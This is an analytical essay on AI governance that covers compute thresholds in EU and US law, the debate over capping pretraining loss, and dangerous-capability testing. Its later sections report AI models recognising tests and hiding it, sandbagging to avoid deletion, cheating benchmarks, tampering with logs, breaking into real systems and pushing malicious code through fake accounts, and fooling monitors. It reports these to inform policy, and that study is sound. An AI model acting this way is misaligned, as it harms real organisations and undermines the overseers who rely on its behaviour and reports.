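In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds fixed in law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Heim and Koessler agree with her that compute is a crude proxy, but think she has mistaken what a threshold is for. They argue that it should serve only as an "initial filter", after which tests of the model itself determine what its developer must do. Other regulators, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, work this way. The agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full risk assessment. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. *Risk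 thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that making a developer register a harmless model imposes almost no burden.

This is a good answer for harmless models that the filter catches, because tests can clear them. It does much less for dangerous models that the filter misses, because those are never tested, however good the tests are. Efficient algorithms, distillation, later training and long reasoning all allow dangerous models to stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler propose updating the threshold and adding other measures as the proxy becomes less reliable, which they expected to happen gradually. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, four months after their paper appeared. Hooker's objection is therefore still a reason to revise thresholds often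 and to give regulators another way to regulate models below them.

The European Union provided for both. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 2026, defines a model with systemic risk by its "high impact capabilities". Crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). On paper, this is very close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

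The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, and the July text still has 10^25, although the EU had just amended other parts of the Act. This delay is weak evidence that officials have confused compute with danger, because nobody is sure whether the threshold should go up or down.

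A stronger European example is the rule that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1%. A company could make a model much more dangerous with far less than a third, so an official who relied on this test alone would be measuring the compute used instead of the change in the model.

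The revoked American order also used its threshold as a filter, since companies that crossed it had to report but could still release their models.

California and New York rely more heavily on the compute threshold. Both states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and make no allowance for a weak model above the threshold or a strong one below it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires large developers to set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But it defines both "catastrophic risk" and the incidents that developers must report in terms of frontier models, so the compute threshold is part of its definition of danger. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations helped someone make a nerve agent that killed a thousand people, the law would not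 require its developer to report the incident.

The original version of New York's law also covered models made by distilling a frontier model. National Law Review notes that a company with enough revenue could be covered this way even if its own training costs were far lower. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's and removed distillation from the definition. Legislators gave up one of the few provisions aimed at small but capable models in return for a clearer rule. That is a loss if the goal is to prevent catastrophes. Nothing in the record suggests that legislators thought distilled models were safe.

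The same amendments did more damage to the requirements that apply above the threshold. They removed a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The remaining requirements are mostly paperwork, in which developers assess their own models and describe the results. New York's legislators were open about this, as the bill's stated purpose is to create "more transparency".

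Some supporters of these laws see them as a step toward stronger rules. Anthropic backed both, and in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go beyond transparency. He would keep a compute threshold but require outside testers to examine every model above it for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that it found too dangerous. Amodei runs a company that such a law would regulate, and required testing may suit large firms better than small ones. Even so, people who had come to value the threshold for its own sake would have little reason to ask for these additional measures.

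Some proposed treaties would rely on a compute limit alone, without testing the models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a fixed limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Heim and Koessler's defence does not cover such a ban, because no later assessment can clear a harmless model above the limit or catch a dangerous one below it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters of chips that inspectors can monitor, and if any model that can be trained below the threshold stays harmless. Every gain in efficiency makes the second condition harder to meet, so a treaty with a permanently fixed limit would probably stop working.

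## The proposed cap on pretraining loss

Efficiency gains would not undermine a limit on loss the way they undermine a limit on compute, because a developer with better algorithms gets a lower loss from the same compute and reaches the limit sooner. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of the most capable models in the world can therefore already fall below the American compute thresholds.

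OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on loss on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He also published the loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures and a list of objections, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. No company has adopted such a limit yet, so critics have had a chance to find the proxy's faults before anyone depends on it.

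### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score the result. They give the model text it has not seen, look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

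loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Here is an example with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| poured | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| tea | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss is the average, 1.15, and the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

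OpenAI measures loss on a sample of internal code that it keeps out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level. The perplexities in the table follow from the formula.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
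| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki got the last row by extrapolating. He does not know what the new abilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The window is a reason for caution around those values but not an estimate of where danger begins.

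OpenAI may reach the proposed cap soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. The company's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. If its unreleased models keep improving at the faster rate, one will reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

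### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Models soon get nearly full marks on any particular benchmark, but loss has remained a consistent measure for years, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. His urgency comes from what happened in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

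He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a reasoning model's written working for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

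Pretraining loss is a general measure of ability, but it also bears directly on monitoring. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to deteriorate further as models approach the window, and models to notice more often that they are being tested. A cap on loss would therefore limit one of the things that make monitoring harder, even if it did little to limit general ability.

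He names four weaknesses himself. Companies measure loss on different data, loss does not measure what a model can do, improvements made after pretraining do not lower it, and nobody knows how low it can go. Not knowing the minimum makes it hard to space the limits sensibly. Some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, so loss has a floor above zero. Lowering the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but less than a quarter if it were 0.40.

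### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he considers it a much better guide to ability than training compute. But he objects to basing a limit on it. The figures below are from his post, as reported by 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

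| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason with reinforcement learning. A cap of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is considerably more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models from Anthropic likewise had a loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. These comparisons are strong evidence that loss doesn't measure a finished model's ability, as Pachocki had already conceded.

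Kaplan also expects a cap to make pretraining loss an unreliable measure. Developers usually try to inflate their scores, but under a cap they would want a worse loss, and he points out that this would barely hurt them because customers don't pay for low loss. A company could change how it winds down pretraining, or train partly for a goal other than next-token prediction, and still have an equally good product after reinforcement learning. To lower its capability score instead, it would have to make the product worse or lie.

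A model's loss can be a poor measure of its ability. For example, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, yet people could find it extremely useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that auditors could catch such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They worry more about honest changes in training method. If a company trains its models to predict several tokens at once, for instance, it may be unclear whether it is evading the limit.

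Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him as writing, "That may be a more dangerous path." Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring has a flaw, intense training teaches the model to exploit it. Kaplan links some recent misbehaviour to faulty environments.

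He supports this with automated tests of four recent Claude models, where a lower score means less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest pretraining, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to suspect a test and may have behaved well for that reason. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of adding more reinforcement learning to a small model, which is what he fears companies would do. His warning rests mainly on Anthropic's experience with faulty environments and on the incentives, which are fairly clear.

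Kaplan acknowledges the opposite danger, that stronger pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning unseen. He reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning better than earlier models, but replies that developers can build monitors from the stronger models too. Stronger monitors help when there is suspicious behaviour to interpret, but they cannot recover reasoning that a model never wrote down, so they would have to judge by actions alone.

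### One limit for several companies

Anthropic's first Claude model had a loss of 0.313 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had one of 0.99, but Claude was not three times better at prediction. Each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is more predictable than other code. The companies also divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and the negative logarithms add up to 120 for each. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses are 1.0 and 0.8, so a common limit that didn't adjust for this difference would stop the second company first.

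Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. OpenAI employees told Manheim that such adjustments were not hard and that the company was not yet making a specific proposal. He answered that people who want a fair common rule should not leave their rivals to explain why it needs adjusting. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily assemble a shared test set, which would also deal with the differences in code. But they note that Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance.

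Even OpenAI's own series has uncertainties. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the company admits that its sample of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models focus more on code, so measuring loss on code could exaggerate their progress. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little sign of this in models whose parameters anyone can download. His results hardly changed when he used web pages or a mixture of other texts instead of code.

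### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured each one's loss after pretraining in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer, and fitted a linear model that predicts capability from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

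Ivanov is unsure whether this result carries over to companies such as OpenAI. If it does, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would probably move staff and computing power to reinforcement learning, which would speed up progress at fixed loss. But that progress could also slow down if there is a limit to what later training can extract from the same starting point. OpenAI's history gives some reason to expect a smaller effect than Ivanov's result implies. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost three years apart with little difference in loss, so a cap slightly below GPT-4's level would have prevented hardly any of the company's progress in that time. Pretraining has contributed much more since GPT-5.3, so a cap imposed now would probably have a larger effect than one imposed in 2023.

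Halving the speed would still be useful if researchers used the time well. Suppose a reliable successor to chain-of-thought monitoring takes two years to build. Without a cap, models would advance in that time by two years' worth of progress at the current rate. With a cap, they would advance by about twelve and a half months' worth on Ivanov's central estimate, or between eight and eighteen months' worth on his interval. The new monitors would have to handle a smaller increase in capability, but they would still have to work on models much more capable than today's.

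The cap would also merely postpone some of the progress. Companies could keep inventing better pretraining methods without using them on their largest models, then catch up quickly once someone relaxed the limit, broke it or stole the methods. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan also raises this problem. Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes a cap harmful only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They would prefer to restrict the invention of new pretraining methods as well.

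### The number and the milestone

Pachocki's proposal combines a number with a milestone, and the milestone reflects his goal that people can still understand and supervise AI as it becomes more capable. A loss of 0.70 has no value in itself, and if monitoring were good enough there would be no reason to stay above it. The number is useful because it determines when the obligation to have better monitoring takes effect. Without a measurable threshold, a promise to monitor models adequately is easy to weaken. Larsen and colleagues consider a limit on loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe.

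The proposal defines the milestone much less precisely than the numerical limit. "The development of a successor" to current monitors could mean a method that catches nearly all misbehaviour or any new method, however poorly it works. A usable milestone would have to specify, for example, what share of deliberately planted misbehaviour a monitor must catch in models that may detect they are being tested, and who checks the result. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, companies that kept their word would have to wait at the first limit for a long time, under commercial pressure to accept a weaker milestone.

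Larsen and colleagues examined a version without the milestone, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They concluded that this would be good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, since companies could amend a crude standard later, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They also thought it plausible that reinforcement learning on existing models could produce an AI better than any human AI researcher, which could then help build still more capable systems despite the cap. A company could comply with the cap and still lose the ability to supervise its models.

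None of this shows that Pachocki made a substitution error, since he states what the cap is for, when developers should lift it and where loss fails as a measure. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitors, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. These additions would cover much of what loss leaves out, but they do not define when monitoring is good enough to continue. If companies adopt the cap before anyone defines that, they will have no agreed reason to lift it when monitoring improves or to keep it when a rival gets close.

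## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Developers need one to find out whether a finished model could, for example, break into a power grid, because they can't tell from its compute or loss. They also run alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves while it pursues a task, such as whether it cheats or goes beyond its instructions. Developers need both kinds because a model that follows instructions can still be skilled at hacking.

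A bad result might persuade a developer to stop training, withhold the model, restrict who can use it or add safeguards. The value of a test is roughly:

value of a test = (chance that the result changes a decision × average benefit of the change) − cost of testing

Any harm from testing a model for dangerous capabilities counts against the benefits. If a developer would release the model in the same way whatever the score, the test doesn't make that release safer, although researchers may learn something that helps with a later model. Testing can also do more harm than good on average, if reassuring scores persuade people to release a dangerous model that they would otherwise have held back.

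### From a score to a release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows how a test result can affect a decision. The company's Preparedness Framework is its policy on which capabilities call for extra safeguards. OpenAI says a model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

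In preliminary tests, Astra did well enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The company scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security before it had a firm answer. Before the release, OpenAI also announced that only a group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities at first. Astra's final rating was Critical, the first for any OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists further responses, including stronger protections against harmful hacking started by a user or by the model itself, stricter isolation of the model inside the company, and encryption of its saved copies. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported that the rating also delayed public access.

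OpenAI released the model anyway, on 3 September. Whether that was wise depends on how well the safeguards hold, which a capability evaluation does not measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests safeguards separately by trying to get round them. According to the UK government, the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, but a skilled attacker could still find one within a day.

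Some of Astra's test results came too late to affect the launch. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) added scores from updated alignment evaluations to the model's system card, the developer's public report on its tests and safeguards.

The clearest case of a company holding a model back is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supported the judgement that this model was different, finding continued improvement on individual hacking challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Anthropic said that its formal safety policy had not required the restriction, so the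 findings influenced people's judgement without triggering a rule. They can't be said to have reversed a decision either, since Anthropic had not publicly planned a general release.

The restriction did not last long for the models that followed. By June, Anthropic had released the most capable model it had ever trained, in two forms. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and went to a few trusted partners. Users lost access to both on 12 June, but Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* attributes this to a US export-control directive and mentions no test. In all these cases, test results affected who could use a model and with what protections, but did not stop a company from finishing a dangerous model or putting it to use.

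### Safetywashing

If results seldom stop anything, perhaps companies run tests mainly to look responsible. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which benchmarks make one version of this possible. In this scenario, a company trains a larger model, the model's score on a "safety" benchmark rises along with everything else, and the company announces progress on safety.

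They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A statistical method called principal component analysis gave them the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed with Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, the formula is:

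correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank first to fifth on capability and, in the same order, first, third, second, fifth and fourth on safety. Four of them have ranks that differ by one, so the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8.

| Benchmark | How it works | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
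|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An AI judge rates answers to 80 conversational questions | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users vote between two anonymous models | 0.621 | 0.615 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so MT-Bench correlated with general ability at least as strongly as those tests did with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could raise its scores on either benchmark without making its models safer, and they recommended that the makers of new safety benchmarks publish each benchmark's correlation with general ability.

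The finding is convincing for these two benchmarks, though not very surprising, since both measure whether people like a model's answers, and people like competent answers. A high correlation does not prove that an improvement in safety is illusory. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models may really cause fewer accidents. They argue that a company deserves no credit for safety research when ordinary scaling would have produced the same improvement.

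It is not a flaw in a capability evaluation if scores rise with general ability, because a high score on a hacking test indicates danger. It is more of a problem for alignment evaluations, where a good score may partly reflect capability. In Kaplan's comparison of four Claude models, the one with the strongest pretraining misbehaved least, as one would expect if his test were partly measuring capability. But AISI found the opposite when it tested models for sabotage. Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6, and its outputs were more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Since the more capable model did worse, AISI's test is measuring something other than general ability.

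### What score would have been too high

A company can run a sound test and still draw a conclusion that the results do not support. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for this problem. In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems using the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, but no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

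Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk, and Mowshowitz agreed. But he wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold", and he doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. A company that sets its threshold after seeing the results can always set it above them. In his view, Anthropic gathers a great deal of data, then decides on instinct, and usually decides well.

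Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic decided badly when it said the model had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz is only one reviewer, and a company may have good reasons to leave a threshold partly to judgement, since any fixed number can become a target. But outsiders then can't tell whether the company judged carefully or chose the answer that suited it.

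AISI's own figures are also incomplete. It tests only a limited number of scenarios. When it counted how often models cheat in its evaluations, it described the results as lower bounds because its detection software could miss some cases.

### Models that suspect a test

A passing score is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon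 wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model may consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and even if it does believe so, it may not act differently. Anthropic's measure was closer to a change in behaviour. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met the standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that the system card hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

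Reading what a model writes is not enough to tell whether it recognizes that it is being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker a pass could be as evidence of safety if a model can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. If a dangerous model recognises the test and hides the tendency, it always passes. Otherwise, the test catches it 90% of the time. A safe model always passes.

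| How often a dangerous model hides its tendency | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model is dangerous, given that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 2% |
| 43% of the time | 49% | 11% |
| 96% of the time | 96% | 19% |

In the bottom row, the developer has learned almost nothing from the pass, because the chance of danger was already 20% before the test. The table uses the percentages reported for Mythos 5.2, but neither measures hiding, and the true rate could be far lower. A failed test is strong evidence of danger in every row, because a safe model never fails.

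In real tests, a model may also misbehave because it thinks nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation, though some people would excuse such behaviour as play-acting. The paper found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

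Capability evaluations have a similar weakness, because a model can fail them on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, expects such problems to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing what they know about a test.

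### Tests that broke into real systems

Testers usually measure what a model can do by switching off the safeguards that protect the public and then asking it to attack something. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had taken action against real organisations or people.

OpenAI's incident was the largest. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by METR and the research group Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents discovered a way to cheat on a hacking benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company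 that hosts AI models and data, to steal the benchmark's solutions. The break-in was much better evidence of the agents' hacking ability than a score obtained by cheating would have been.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Apart from the removals they noted, the investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically, to look for the motives behind the worst ones, and ideally to let independent researchers investigate. Astra took no part in the attack, but OpenAI tightened the isolation of Astra and similar models before the September release.

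The AISI incident happened during a hacking exercise in which the institute had deliberately given models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests and has improved its security and monitoring.

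Anthropic found its own cases by searching old records. It disclosed three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. An outside partner had built all the exercises. Testers told the models they had no internet access, but because of a set-up mistake, they did. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was part of the exercise, and it copied user data and deleted records.

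Anthropic first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the models had tried to conceal their actions or had goals beyond the exercise.

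Anthropic admits that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, because it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no legitimate solution. It has since added a simulation of this kind, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic has also improved its monitoring, set stricter requirements for outside partners, and given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

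Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether that drop in newer models comes from better training or from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training, which is some evidence that the improvement is real.

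One repair, cutting tests off from the internet, protects outsiders but may also make it easier for the model to recognise a test, which would make a pass weaker evidence. Testers can reduce this problem by building better imitations of the internet or by studying records of ordinary use, which contain fewer signs of a test. The repairs still count against the idea that testing has become an end in itself, since an organisation that only wanted scores had little reason to search 481 million transcripts for evidence that its own tests had failed.

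### Safety cases and the stamp of approval

Some people want to use test results to decide whether AI companies may proceed. Before releasing a model, a company would write a safety case, and outside auditors would review the argument. If the auditors found it unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that this would fail in practice.

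Westover claims that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, and the cases would be confusing and controversial. Companies would also be under great pressure to keep going. He expects doubtful cases to pass and companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", which he calls a sort of safetywashing.

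The outcome depends on how much pressure auditors face to approve models. If nobody can make a compelling case, a strict auditor would reject every dangerous model, and the scheme would amount to a halt. Westover worries that too long a pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first, but he treats this as a minor objection and thinks approval is more likely. His prediction is plausible if companies choose and pay their auditors, but less so if a government appoints them and a refusal has legal force.

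The Mythos 5 incident gives him some support. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the records of that run, and the monitor missed the attack because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Human auditors might be harder to fool, but they would also be reading a long argument written to win their approval.

Westover has a separate objection that applies even to perfect tests. He imagines a magic box that always shows correctly whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. A company could follow the box's results and still have its methods stolen by a government that would use them recklessly. Waiting for the box to show danger is also like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. And a company that has to stop when its models behave badly has a reason not to give them tasks where they might,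 such as hacking tests. Skipping those tasks would give everyone a false sense of security.

He still wants governments to take assessments of particular models into account, but he would immediately limit the use of AI in AI research while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. He bases his claim that development is already going too fast partly on the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation.

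The best argument for testing in 2026 is that the results inform developers' decisions. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards because of test results. According to the UK government, companies also use AISI's findings to strengthen their models' protections. After its own incidents, Anthropic cited the difficulty of building reliable alignment evaluations as one reason to support slower development. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, it also reported "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures. Tests can therefore be useful even when they don't reassure anyone, as long as the people who run them admit this.

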